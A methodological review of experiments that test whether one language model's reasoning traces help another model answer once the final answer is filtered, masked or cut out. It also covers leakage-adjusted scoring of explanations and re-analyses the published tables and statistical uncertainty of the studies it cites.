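| Nemotron-1.5B | 10% | 39% → 26% | 41% → 34% | 38% → 31% | 13% → 14% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 40% → 44% | 40% → 37% | 40% → 40% | 13% → 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 43% → 43% | 40% → 39% | 45% → 39% | 21% → 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 42% → 40% | 41% → 38% | 40% → 40% | 22% → 30% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 39% → 44% | 41% → 37% | 41% → 41% | 29% → 34% |

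The two smallest readers got nearly all the benefit. The other three averaged 40% with no trace and 41% or 42% with a full trace from a good writer, so they had almost no gain to retain. For the two small readers alone, the retained shares are 82%, 81% and 86%. The wider spread in the first table therefore comes mostly from small score changes among the other three.

The smallest reader's score fell the most when the filter removed the answer. With GPT-OSS traces, it dropped from 39% to 26%, still well above the 10% it scored with no trace. The model had probably copied some answers that it couldn't work out from the remaining steps. OpenThinker, which is only a few times larger, showed no drop on the same traces.

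Filtering can also help. The three largest readers averaged 40% on their own, 24% with Nemotron's traces, and 29% with the filtered traces. The filter presumably removed many wrong answers, but the flawed reasoning, and any wrong answers left in it, still misled the readers.

Wrong answers make the results harder to interpret for good writers too. GPT-OSS got only 43% of these questions right with its own trace, so more than half of its traces probably ended in a wrong answer. A reader that copies every answer gains on some questions and loses on others. Filtering undoes both effects, so average accuracy could stay the same even if many individual answers changed. With full traces from the three good writers, all five readers scored between 38% and 45%, close to the writers' own accuracy, as one would expect if they mostly adopted the writer's conclusion. The published averages can't show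 how often that happened, but separate results for traces with right and wrong answers would.

The sample is also small. If filtering switches a fifth of a reader's answers between right and wrong, the standard error of that reader's difference is about 4.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the average over five readers is at least 2 points. The average losses for the three good writers were 1.2, 3.6 and 2.6 points, so we can't rank the writers by how well their traces held up under filtering. The 13-point loss for the smallest reader is harder to attribute to chance, though it is the largest of many comparisons.

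The unaudited filter adds further uncertainty. Pal and colleagues repeated their analysis on a version of MedCalc-Bench with corrected reference answers and found the same trends in agreement. But agreement between readers doesn't depend on the reference answers, so this check adds little confidence in the accuracy figures.

The Instruction Induction results are weaker evidence about filtering. They were scored with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The score rose only from 0.55 with no trace to about 0.60 with traces from good writers, filtered or not. Four kinds of filtered trace gave the same scores, to two decimal places, for all five readers. A measure that varies so little with the trace is unlikely to detect the loss of an answer sentence. Some scores also jumped by a large, unexplained amount. GPT-OSS, for example, scored 0.52 with QwQ's full traces and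 0.61 with the filtered ones.

### Agreement can rise without accuracy

Pal and colleagues also trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and gave the models' traces to the same five readers.

| Writer | Writer's own accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before training | 11% | 30% | 11% |
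| The same model, after training | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| The same model, after training | 45% | 44% | 46% |

After training, the DeepSeek model's traces led readers to the same answer more than three times as often, but the readers were no more accurate than with an empty trace. With Llama's traces, both agreement and accuracy improved after training. Researchers therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether a trace contains useful reasoning.

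### Five levels of answer visibility

Wu and colleagues used 158 short Chinese problems from RoR-Bench, which changes a detail in familiar questions so that the familiar answer is wrong. One problem asks how many corners a square has after a change to its sides. The expected answer is four, but models not given the answer tend to say five, probably because they are repeating the answer to a similar puzzle. Given only the question, ten models scored 28.17% on average.

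The researchers then varied how much the prompt revealed about the correct answer. Average accuracy was 84.75% when the prompt stated the answer without any reasoning and 76.96% when the answer appeared only inside a trace. It fell to 57.85% when GPT-4o masked the answer in the trace, and to 46.46% when the sentences that revealed the answer were removed.

The averages for the answer-only and question-only conditions cover all ten models, but those for the other three conditions cover only the five that expose their traces. The next table covers those five and adds their retained shares.

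| Model | Answer only | Full trace | Masked | Answer sentences removed | Question only | Retained, masked | Retained, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.0% | 84.2% | 55.1% | 46.8% | 23.4% | 52% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.4% | 81.7% | 58.2% | 40.5% | 25.3% | 58% | 27% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 86.7% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 50.6% | 33.5% | 71% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini Fast | 88.6% | 71.5% | 60.8% | 52.5% | 32.3% | 73% | 52% |
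| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.7% | 77.2% | 55.7% | 41.8% | 28.5% | 56% | 27% |
| Average | 89.5% | 77.0% | 57.8% | 46.5% | 28.6% | 60% | 37% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise a drop of 26.90 points when the answer is masked, but they measure it against the answer-only score. That comparison also adds a trace and leaves out five models. Comparing the masked trace with the same trace unmasked isolates the effect of hiding the answer. The drop is then 19.11 points, ranging from 11 for the two Grok models to 29 for DeepSeek-R1.

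Masked traces also raised accuracy by about 29 points over the question alone, and even traces without answer sentences added 18 points. The 29-point gain is large for questions designed to trigger a wrong answer, and it fits poorly with the paper's claim that models have a "severely limited" ability to find the answer from reasoning.

Another comparison suggests that the readers weren't just copying the traces' conclusions. The five models produced the traces in runs where they already had the correct answer, and they gave that answer 89.5% of the time. If the traces stated their conclusions, a reader that always copied them should have scored about the same. The readers scored 77.0%, so they apparently answered a fair number of questions incorrectly after reading a trace with the correct answer.

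The results support a weaker version of the paper's conclusion. Stating the answer helped these models more than any reasoning did, and masking it in the trace removed between about a quarter and a half of the accuracy gain from the full trace, depending on the model. With 158 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, so differences between individual models are less certain than the overall pattern.

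### Masking and removal

The 11-point gap between the masked and answer-removed traces leaves open which version is closer to a properly filtered trace.

If the masked traces leak the answer, the 60% figure is too high. The words around a placeholder can narrow the options. In "so the square still has MASK corners", for example, "still" implies that the number hasn't changed.

If the filter removed reasoning along with the answer, 37% is too low. This is especially likely with trick questions, where noticing the trick can be nearly the same as giving the answer. Suppose the clinic question didn't say how many hours the clinic was open. The key step would be "We don't know how long the clinic was open", and the answer would be "It can't be determined". A strict filter would delete both, leaving the reader with none of the reasoning that mattered.

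The gap also varies by model, from 8 points for DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Fast to 18 for QwQ. That could reflect how each model writes, how each one reads, or chance.

### When the answer and the reasoning conflict

In another test, Wu and colleagues paired right answers with wrong reasoning and wrong answers with right reasoning. They took the wrong answers and reasoning from the original version of each problem, so these looked plausible but didn't fit the altered version. The table gives the averages for the same five models. The figure for right answers with right reasoning comes from the full-trace condition, which is the nearest equivalent.

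| | Right reasoning | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 76.96% | 56.58% |
| Wrong answer | 41.39% | 8.10% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models prioritize the answer, because the models scored 56.58% with a right answer and wrong reasoning but 41.39% with right reasoning and a wrong answer. The full table shows that the answer has the larger effect, but the reasoning also has a substantial one. Switching from a wrong answer to a right one adds 36 or 48 points, depending on the reasoning, and switching from wrong reasoning to right reasoning adds 20 or 33, depending on the answer. Even with a wrong answer, right reasoning raised scores 13 points above those with the question alone.

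Results also varied between models, which the average does not show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65% with the right answer and wrong reasoning, but only 25% with the wrong answer and right reasoning. Grok 3 Mini Fast scored 55% and 52%, which shows no clear preference.

Wu and colleagues don't describe removing the answer from the reasoning in this test, so the effect of the reasoning itself is uncertain. If the right reasoning still ended in the right answer, the prompt contained two competing answers, and some of the 41.39% could come from models that copied the one in the trace.

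Another experiment gave the models a correct answer with no trace, but warned them that "the reference answers are incorrect". DeepSeek-R1 still scored 51.3%, compared with 93.0% without the warning and 23.4% with no answer. On average, the models referred to the answer they had been given in only about 20% of their responses. Because a model can use an answer without showing any sign of it in its response, these experiments need to remove the answer rather than ask the model whether it copied.

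### Traces written with the answer known

Wu and colleagues suggest that much of what models present as reasoning may be justification written after the fact. Their own traces aren't a test of this, because the writers already had the correct answer. Justifying a known answer is a different task from finding one, and it may produce a different kind of text.

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two traces for each of 935 mathematics problems. For the first, the model saw only the problem. For the second, it also saw the answer and had to write reasoning that reached it. They kept only the problems for which both traces reached the correct answer.

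| | Answer unknown | Answer known |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) point where the answer first appears | 59% of the way through | 30% of the way through |
| Traces that state it in the first 5% | 13% | 42% |
| Median length in characters | 24,700 | 18,200 |

Copies of Qwen3-8B were trained on each set of traces to test whether the difference mattered. The copy trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on the other set scored 78.9%. Truncating the longer traces to match the shorter ones barely changed the results, so length didn't cause the gap.

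Most of the loss came from telling the model to argue towards the answer rather than from showing it the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first, the loss fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two more neutral prompts, it was 1.3 and 0.7 points.

Lee and colleagues also tested filtered traces as training data. They took the 438 traces that stated the known answer early and deleted the line where it first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text. A model scored 64.2% when trained on the original traces, 88.8% when trained on the edited ones, and 94.0% when trained on traces for the same problems written without the answer. The early answer line therefore accounted for most of the harm, and the rest of the text was nearly as good for training as a trace written without the answer.

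A writer that knows the answer could bias a filter experiment's result in either direction. If the answer appears early and often, the filter is more likely to miss an instance, which would make the trace look more useful than it is. If the writer asserts the answer where it would otherwise have worked it out, less reasoning remains after filtering, which would make reasoning in general look less useful than it is. Lee and colleagues' edited traces suggest that the loss of reasoning may be modest, but this may not carry over, because training on a trace differs from answering from it.

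The bias may also be small. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, had a 3-billion-parameter model write explanations for 1,000 GSM8K problems, with and without a private answer key. They then gave the same model openings of the explanations, without the key, and made it answer immediately. Given the first 10% of the text, it was right 12.6% of the time when the explanation had been written with the key and 11.3% when it had been written without. Accuracy stayed similar for the two kinds of explanation until near the end. With complete explanations, it was 89.6% for those written with the key and 78.4% for those written without, mainly because more of the explanations written with the key ended correctly.

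These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Shen and colleagues told the writer to explain the problem as if deriving the answer, an instruction similar to the one that removed most of the damage in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The explanations in Shen and colleagues' experiment were also only a few hundred tokens long. The effect also varies between models. Lee and colleagues tested eight, and giving them the answer made some state it early far more often but had no such effect on a DeepSeek model based on Llama. Wu and colleagues tested none of these eight, so the size of the bias in their results is unknown.

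When Shen and colleagues left the answer key in the prompt, the model answered 99.8% of the problems correctly with no explanation. To test a model on its own trace, researchers therefore have to remove the answer from the rest of its context as well as from the trace.

Using traces written without the answer would be a difficult fix on RoR-Bench, because the models would get only about three in ten problems right. Researchers could collect many attempts per problem and keep some that reach the correct answer, but that would leave them with the easier problems, and they would need a new question-only baseline for those.

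### Other ways of removing the answer

Accuracy barely changed when Wang and Wei used a program, rather than a language model, to delete sentences that matched templates for declaring an answer. These sentences made up between 3% and 11% of the words, depending on the question set. The test used MMLU-Pro, MedQA (medical exam questions) and LogiQA (logic questions), with 1,500 examples for each condition but only one pairing of writer and reader.

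Templates miss paraphrases, and in multiple-choice questions the trace can also point to an option by repeating its wording. Wang and Wei therefore deleted every word that the trace shared with the correct option, which lowered accuracy only slightly. Replacing those words with words from a wrong option lowered accuracy more, but the reader chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time. The altered text seems to have disrupted the reader's reasoning rather than supplied an answer to copy. This is strong evidence that this reader was not simply copying, unlike the very small models in Liu's experiments, which usually repeated a planted number.

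The question format probably explains part of the difference from Wu and colleagues' results. A partial argument may be enough for the reader to recognise the right answer when the options are visible, but on an open question it has to produce the answer itself.

Masking an answer can also change how confident a model is. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images and text, on visual mathematics problems. Writing a trace raised the model's accuracy from 62.9% to 72.9% but made its confidence a much worse guide to which answers were right. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of right above wrong answers and 0 is no better than chance, three measures of confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.53 without a trace and about 0.1 with one. Masking the answer in the trace raised the scores to between 0.18 and 0.26. Masking the same number of random tokens instead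 lowered them to around zero, so the improvement came from hiding the answer. A model that has just read an answer apparently becomes confident in it whether or not it is right, though this explains only part of the decline.

Reasoning without a stated answer can also mislead. Aggarwal and colleagues asked each writer to add a subtle but fatal error to its own trace and to leave out the final answer. They then gave these traces to readers on questions the readers had answered correctly alone, and the readers got 49% wrong on GSM8K and 28% wrong on a set of science questions. The readers had no answer line to copy, so the faulty steps must have caused many of these errors. However, the researchers report no check that the writers actually left the answer out. Annotators also judged about a quarter of the altered traces incoherent, so some readers may have failed because the text made no sense.

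The effect depended heavily on which model wrote the trace. On GSM8K, altered traces from Phi-4-Reasoning turned 77% of the reader models' correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-R1-14B, which often ignored the instruction and returned a correct trace.

The choice of reader mattered more when the traces were correct. With correct traces, Phi-4 recovered 99% of the GSM8K questions it had got wrong alone, while Falcon3-10B recovered only 49%. The Falcon3 result is hard to reconcile with the same paper's report that it matched the writers' answers on 97% of all GSM8K questions. If Falcon3 failed to recover half of its mistakes on questions that every writer had answered correctly, it disagreed with the writers on about 350 of the 1,319 questions, so agreement could have been 73% at most. Perhaps the traces included the final answer when agreement was measured but only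 the reasoning when recovery was measured, but the paper doesn't say.

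## Cutting the trace before the answer appears

Researchers can also remove the answer without editing the trace, by giving the reader only the text that comes before it. A *prefix* is the text from the start of a trace up to some cut. Researchers usually test prefixes of increasing length and note where the answer first appears. If the reader's accuracy rises before that point, the earlier text probably helped, but if it rises only at that point, the reader may just be copying the answer.

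Cutting the clinic trace between steps gives five prefixes. 64 first appears in step 3, so the longest clean prefix is steps 1 and 2, which is also what a filter with the middle cut-off would leave. Cutting and filtering give different results when a trace mentions the answer early or continues reasoning after it.

### Ten prefixes of each trace

Cheng and colleagues used prefixes to study how one model's trace helps another. Their writers were GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Their four readers were weaker models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which makes twelve pairs of writer and reader. The procedure was the same for AIME, MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic:

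1. The writer solves each problem once, and the researchers keep its trace.
2. A program divides the trace into ten segments of roughly equal length, cutting between sentences where possible.
3. The reader gets the problem with the first segment, then with the first two, and so on up to the full trace.
4. For each prefix, the reader makes five attempts in force-answer mode and five in free-generation mode. Its most common answer in each mode counts.
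5. The researchers record the first prefix that states the complete correct answer and the first one from which the reader gets the problem right.

They located the answer with a number search on AIME and with their hand-checked judge on the other two sets. The table shows how often a reader's first correct answer came before the complete answer appeared in the trace.

| Problem set | Force-answer mode | Free-generation mode |
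|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | Not given |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

### AIME

In force-answer mode, 94.5% of first correct answers on AIME came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the trace. When readers of very different ability were given the same writer's traces, their accuracy also rose almost together. Both results suggest that the readers mostly took the answer from the text.

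The percentage is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because each segment is a tenth of a trace, and the one that first states the answer usually also contains the calculation leading up to it. A reader that starts answering correctly after seeing that segment may have copied the number or done the last step itself. Cutting the trace immediately before the answer, as Liu did on grade-school problems, can separate these two cases. False matches in the number search would also make some answers seem to appear earlier than they did.

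In free-generation mode, 88.11% of the readers' first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the trace. The readers can't have copied the answer in these cases, but they may have solved some of the problems without help. On their own, they solved 34% of the AIME problems on average, while the writers solved 77%. The 88.11% covers only problems that the writer got right, and Cheng and colleagues don't say that they excluded those the reader could solve alone. If the writers also solved nearly all the problems that the readers could solve alone, those problems could account for about half of the early correct answers.

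The researchers did exclude such problems from their analysis of 494 useful prefixes. About half of these prefixes gave a general approach, and about half contained concrete progress. In one problem, players of a game remove one or four tokens at a time. The useful prefix described how to tell winning positions from losing ones but didn't yet identify which were which. In another problem, three whole numbers add up to 300 and satisfy a second, more complicated condition. The useful prefix already contained a simplified form of that condition, 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000.

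The 90 AIME problems gave 1,080 combinations of writer, reader and problem. In about 700 of them, the reader would have failed without help. In roughly 70% of those, a prefix without the answer was eventually enough for the reader to solve the problem.

Each longer prefix gives the reader another chance, so some of its eventual successes may be luck. A reader with a one-in-ten chance of guessing a problem right would succeed at least once in nine tries 61% of the time. Taking the most common of five answers makes lucky successes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Accuracy generally rose as the prefixes got longer, so luck can't explain all the successes. A better measure would compare the reader's accuracy on the last prefix before the answer appears with its accuracy without a trace.

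Readers also tend to agree only after the answer has appeared. When all four readers gave the same answer to an AIME problem, the correct answer was already in the prefix 67% of the time. When they agreed on two prefixes in a row, it had appeared 92% of the time. Studies that measure agreement therefore need to remove the answer as carefully as studies that measure accuracy.

### Multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles

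On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the trace, even in force-answer mode. This is weak evidence of what the traces contribute, because readers can answer many of these questions from memory and sometimes guess right among ten options.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, compared each answer with the one the same reader gave to the question alone. They used traces from seven models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. One reader was Jev, a model that chooses among given options without writing any text. Jev answered 66.7% of the questions correctly without a trace. When the trace was cut a tenth of the way through, 6.2% of Jev's answers changed from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong, a net gain of 2.5 points. With the cut at the end of the trace, the net gain was 9.2 points for Jev and almost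 20 for GPT-6 Luna, which started at 56%.

The useful text came at different points in the trace for different subjects. On a set of hard medical questions, the text before a cut at one tenth of the trace raised Jev's accuracy by 8.6 points. On GPQA Diamond, the text before the same cut lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, but the text before a cut at the end raised it by 10.9. The text could include the answer, so these figures don't measure the effect of reasoning alone. Readers also saw only about the last 1,000 tokens before each cut, so the figures for later cuts don't show the effect of the whole trace.

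ZebraLogic shows that when an answer has many parts, checking only for the complete answer can miss copying. In force-answer mode, 40.1% of first correct answers came before the complete solution appeared, but by the time readers first got a puzzle right in this mode, they had seen 82.8% of the solution's individual components on average. They probably copied most of the solution and filled in the rest. In free-generation mode, they had seen only 37.7%, so they must have worked out much more of it themselves.

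### Transfer utility

Roytburg and colleagues used prefixes to calculate *transfer utility*, a score for comparing the models that wrote the traces. They took correct traces from twelve open models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and law-school admission questions (LSAT). Two reader models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, received prefixes ending at every third sentence of each trace and could add up to 1,024 tokens to each prefix.

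Plotting the readers' accuracy against the share of the trace they have seen gives a curve. The researchers divide the horizontal axis into 50 equal intervals, which they call bins, and calculate two scores:

```
first-order score  = average of A(x) over all bins x
second-order score = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log 50
```

Here A(x) is the readers' accuracy in bin x, and h(x) is the share of traces from which a reader first gets the right answer in bin x, out of those from which it ever does.

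The first-order score is high when readers succeed early and stay correct. A reader that fails after step 1 of the clinic trace but succeeds after each later step scores 80%, because it is right at four of five points. But a trace that opened with "The answer is 64" would score 100%, so using the first-order score alone would reward a writer for stating the answer at the start.

The second-order score is meant to correct for this. It uses entropy to measure how evenly the first successes are spread over the bins. If a writer always states the answer at once, all first successes fall in the first bin and the score is 0. The score is also near 0 if everything useful comes at the very end. If half the first successes fall in one bin and half in another, the score is log 2 / log 50, or 18%. An even spread over all 50 bins scores 100%.

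However, the score measures the spread across a writer's traces, not within each one. Suppose a writer states the answer at a random point in each trace, and nothing before that point helps. First successes would then be spread evenly, and the writer would score close to 100%.

The second-order score also depends heavily on trace length, with a rank correlation of −0.91 (−1 would mean exactly reversed order). The testing schedule may explain part of this. A reader that can solve a problem unaided will usually be right at the first test, after three sentences, which is 1% of the way through a 300-sentence trace but 10% of the way through a 30-sentence one. These successes are therefore concentrated in the first bin for long traces but spread over several bins for short ones.

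The table shows the results on MATH. The answer-free column shows the first-order score calculated only from prefixes in which a program found no statement of the answer.

| Writer | Writer's accuracy | Tokens per trace | First-order | First-order, answer-free | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% | 43.1% | 83.3% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 57.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
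| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 54.9% | 50.7% | 78.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 52.8% | 55.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 2,377 | 43.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89% | 2,092 | 41.6% | 45.0% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 79% | 1,318 | 40.6% | 42.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 610 | 40.1% | 37.6% | 89.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 593 | 39.1% | 37.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 748 | 35.9% | 32.3% | 87.5% |
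| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% | 29.9% | 84.7% |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 34.2% | 34.6% | 85.3% |

The two most accurate writers are near the bottom on the first-order score. Across all three question sets, the rank correlation between a writer's accuracy and its first-order score is −0.39. Longer traces tend to score higher (correlation 0.68). When Roytburg and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, the ranking on LSAT stayed much the same, but the rankings on MATH and GPQA only loosely resembled the originals (correlations of 0.41 and 0.44). GPT-OSS-120B's low score may therefore reflect the length of its traces as much as the clarity of its explanations.

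Kimi-K2 has the highest first-order score on MATH, but much of that score seems to come from prefixes that state the answer. When those prefixes are removed, it drops from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. OpenReasoning-32B's score barely changes on MATH, and it then ranks first on all three sets. Some of the "answer-free" prefixes probably still contain the answer, since the program found no answer in 16% of the correct MATH traces and caught only 74% of the answer statements in a hand-labelled sample.

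The scores also don't account for the readers' accuracy without a trace. Both readers solved about a fifth of MATH problems unaided in a related test, so the trace's benefit is much smaller than a first-order score of 35% suggests.

Another test used traces that ended in a wrong answer. If some writers scored well only because their answers were easy to copy, readers should do especially badly with those writers' wrong traces. Readers' accuracy fell by 33 points on average, but writers that ranked high on correct traces also tended to rank high on wrong ones (correlations of 0.64 to 0.81), which suggests that the ranking reflects more than copying.

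Transfer utility may also indicate how easily a weak model can check a trace. When Phi-3-Mini checked MATH traces for planted errors, it raised fewer false alarms relative to real errors in traces from writers with higher first-order scores (a correlation of 0.90). A similar pattern on GPQA disappeared after adjusting for length.

### What a cut loses

A prefix contains only the trace's original words in their original order, so nobody has to check whether a filter rewrote them. But the cut removes all the reasoning after the first mention of the answer. If the clinic trace began with "Probably 64, but let me check", no useful prefix would be left, while a filter could delete the guess and keep steps 1 and 2. A cut would also remove any explanation after step 3 of why the 72 didn't already exclude the 8 who left, which a filter would keep.

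How much text a cut removes depends on which model wrote the trace and on what counts as the answer. In Roytburg and colleagues' traces, the first detected answer typically came 87% to 89% of the way through, and 10% to 16% of traces stated it before the halfway point. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B, it typically came at 59%. Some researchers instead stop the model partway and ask for its answer, to find where it first gives its final answer. By that measure, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41% to 52% of the tokens came afterwards. Cutting there would remove far more text than cutting at the first detected answer in Roytburg and colleagues' traces, often before the trace has stated an answer.

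A prefix is also shorter than the full trace. If the reader does worse with it, the cause could be the missing answer, the missing reasoning or both. Measuring the gain from each added segment can help separate them. If accuracy rises by about 3 points per segment and then by 35 points when the answer appears, the extra length can't explain the jump. Adding a plain statement of the answer to the end of the prefix is another useful control. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of length from that of position by comparing pieces of equal relative length from the beginning, middle and end of a trace with randomly chosen ones.

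Their main experiment also shows why prefix tests need a no-trace baseline. They gave four models the openings of their own correct traces and recorded the shortest opening from which each model could give the right answer. The median length was one step in six of the eight combinations of model and problem set. But they defined the shortest possible opening as one step, so a problem the model could have solved from the question alone also counts as needing one step. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the first step contributed anything.

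### Choosing between a cut and a filter

Filtering and cutting both need a rule for what counts as the answer, but a filter has to catch every mention, while a cut only has to find the first. With the 10% miss rate from the audit example, a trace with ten mentions leaks the answer 65% of the time after filtering and 10% of the time after a cut.

False alarms do more damage with a cut than with a filter. In the version of the clinic question where the answer and the arrival rate are both 12, mistaking the arrival rate for the answer would damage only step 1 with a filter, but a cut there would leave no text at all.

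Text cut off before the stated answer can still reveal it, as "72 − 8" does. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) describes a stronger case, in which a model continued from the opening parts of its own successful reasoning. The model completed 62% of the problems when the cut came just before the first operator of the answer, and almost 100% when it came just after. Even without a final expression, the successful reasoning still contained the plan for the rest of the solution. Researchers therefore also have to choose between a narrow and a broad definition of the answer when they test prefixes.

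Cutting is the better choice for a trace like the original clinic one, which works steadily towards an answer and states it near the end. The cut removes little of the reasoning, takes little effort and is easy to check. Of the two methods, only cutting shows where in the trace the reader starts to succeed.

A filter is better than a cut when the model guesses first and reasons afterwards, or returns to the problem after finding an answer. It is usually also better for answers with several parts. If the clinic question had a second part about the share of patients who left, a cut before the 64 would remove all the work on that part, while a filter could remove both results and keep the steps that led to them.

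Researchers who can run both methods can use one to check the other. When the answer first appears near the end of the trace, the filtered trace and the longest clean prefix should be nearly the same text and produce similar scores. If the filtered traces score much higher in these cases, the filter has probably left answers in or added explanations that weren't in the original.

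## Correcting the score for leakage without editing the text

Filtering and cutting both change the text the reader gets. Earlier researchers who studied short written explanations left the text intact and corrected the score for any answer the text revealed. They called the answer the *label*, the explanation a *rationale* and the reader a *simulator*.

Most of the explanations were a sentence or two long, and much of the data came from CoS-E and e-SNLI. CoS-E contains people's explanations of answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In e-SNLI, people explain why one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

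### Predicting what a model will answer

*Simulatability* is how much better a reader predicts a model's answer with the explanation than without it:

```
simulatability = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone
```

The target is the answer the model gave, even if it is wrong. If the writer of the clinic trace concludes 57, a reader that outputs 57 counts as correct. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used the correct answer as the target instead and called the result *Rationale Quality*. Rationale Quality is calculated the same way as the accuracy gain of a full trace.

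The choice of target matters when the model is often wrong. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests, explanations written by people raised a reader's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 69% to 90%. T5, a small language model from 2019, also wrote explanations for its own answers, and these lowered accuracy by 6 points. That model got 35% of the questions wrong, and a clear explanation of a wrong answer leads the reader away from the right one. A low Rationale Quality score can therefore result from poor explanations or from wrong answers.

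Neither measure corrects for leakage. An explanation that consists only of the model's answer should get the highest possible simulatability. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) use this fact in *FRAME* to test such measures. They conclude that simulatability alone can't show whether an explanation is good, because an answer by itself contains almost no information about the reasoning behind it.

### Scoring leaking explanations separately

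Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction, usually shortened to LAS. It takes three steps:

1. Give the reader the explanation without the question. If it predicts the model's answer, flag the explanation as leaking.
2. Calculate simulatability separately for the leaking and the non-leaking explanations.
3. Average the two results, giving each group the same weight whatever its size.

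Here is an invented example with 100 explanations.

| Group | Explanations | Right from the question alone | Right with the explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 40 (50%) | 76 (95%) | +45 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 9 (45%) | −15 points |
| All | 100 | 52 (52%) | 85 (85%) | +33 points |

Plain simulatability is 33 points, which looks excellent. LAS is (45 − 15) / 2, or 15 points, because explanations that didn't give away the answer made the reader's predictions less accurate.

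Hase and colleagues found a similar pattern in real results. On CommonsenseQA, a reader given both the question and the explanation predicted 92.3% of a T5 model's answers and 90.1% of people's answers, so the model's explanations looked slightly better. But the LAS scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for people. With two retrained versions, the model scored 0.3 and 6.3, and people scored 15.5 and 16.2. People's explanations scored higher each time, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

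The reader in these tests was a T5 model with 220 million parameters. Hase and colleagues trained it to predict the answers and randomly hid either the question or the explanation during training. Without this hiding, the reader relied too heavily on the explanations, and its predictions from the question alone were worse than those of a model trained only on questions. That would have made every explanation look more helpful than it was.

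### Checking the flag against people

The reader could predict the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained their own T5 reader on the same data and got 84.8% and 97.7%. Hase and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in the explanations, because people usually mention their choice when they explain it.

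To test the flag, three of the researchers took the reader's place for 600 explanations, giving 1,800 responses. Their results matched the model's on leakage in 468 cases (78%). The model did not flag 87 of the 428 explanations from which a researcher could predict the answer, and it flagged 45 of the 172 from which the researcher could not. The rank correlation between the researchers' results and the model's was 0.53 for leakage but only 0.29 for the scores of individual explanations (+1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no change). LAS is therefore better suited to comparing large sets of explanations than to judging single ones.

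Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, and the ratings didn't follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the reader could get the answer from the explanation alone, so researchers who select highly rated explanations may be selecting for leakage.

In another experiment, they trained a model to write explanations that helped the reader when it also had the question, and penalized explanations that let the reader succeed without it. The penalty reduced the share of leaking explanations on CommonsenseQA from 85.58% to 75.21%. LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, but this change was not statistically significant and was smaller than the spread between the retrained versions above. We therefore can't tell whether the penalty improved the explanations.

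### What the adjusted score gets wrong

When nearly all explanations leak, the leaking group dominates a plain average. Weighting the two groups equally prevents this, but it makes the score depend heavily on the few explanations that don't leak. The e-SNLI test set has 9,824 items, so if 97% of the explanations leak, about 300 explanations determine half of the score. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

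LAS reduces the influence of leakage on the total but doesn't remove it, because equal weighting leaves the effect of copying in the leaking group's score. A reader that can get the answer from the explanation alone will nearly always be right when it also has the question. The group's score is then roughly the share of questions the reader couldn't answer without the explanation, whatever else the explanation contains. In the invented example, the leaking group's 45 points could come entirely from copying.

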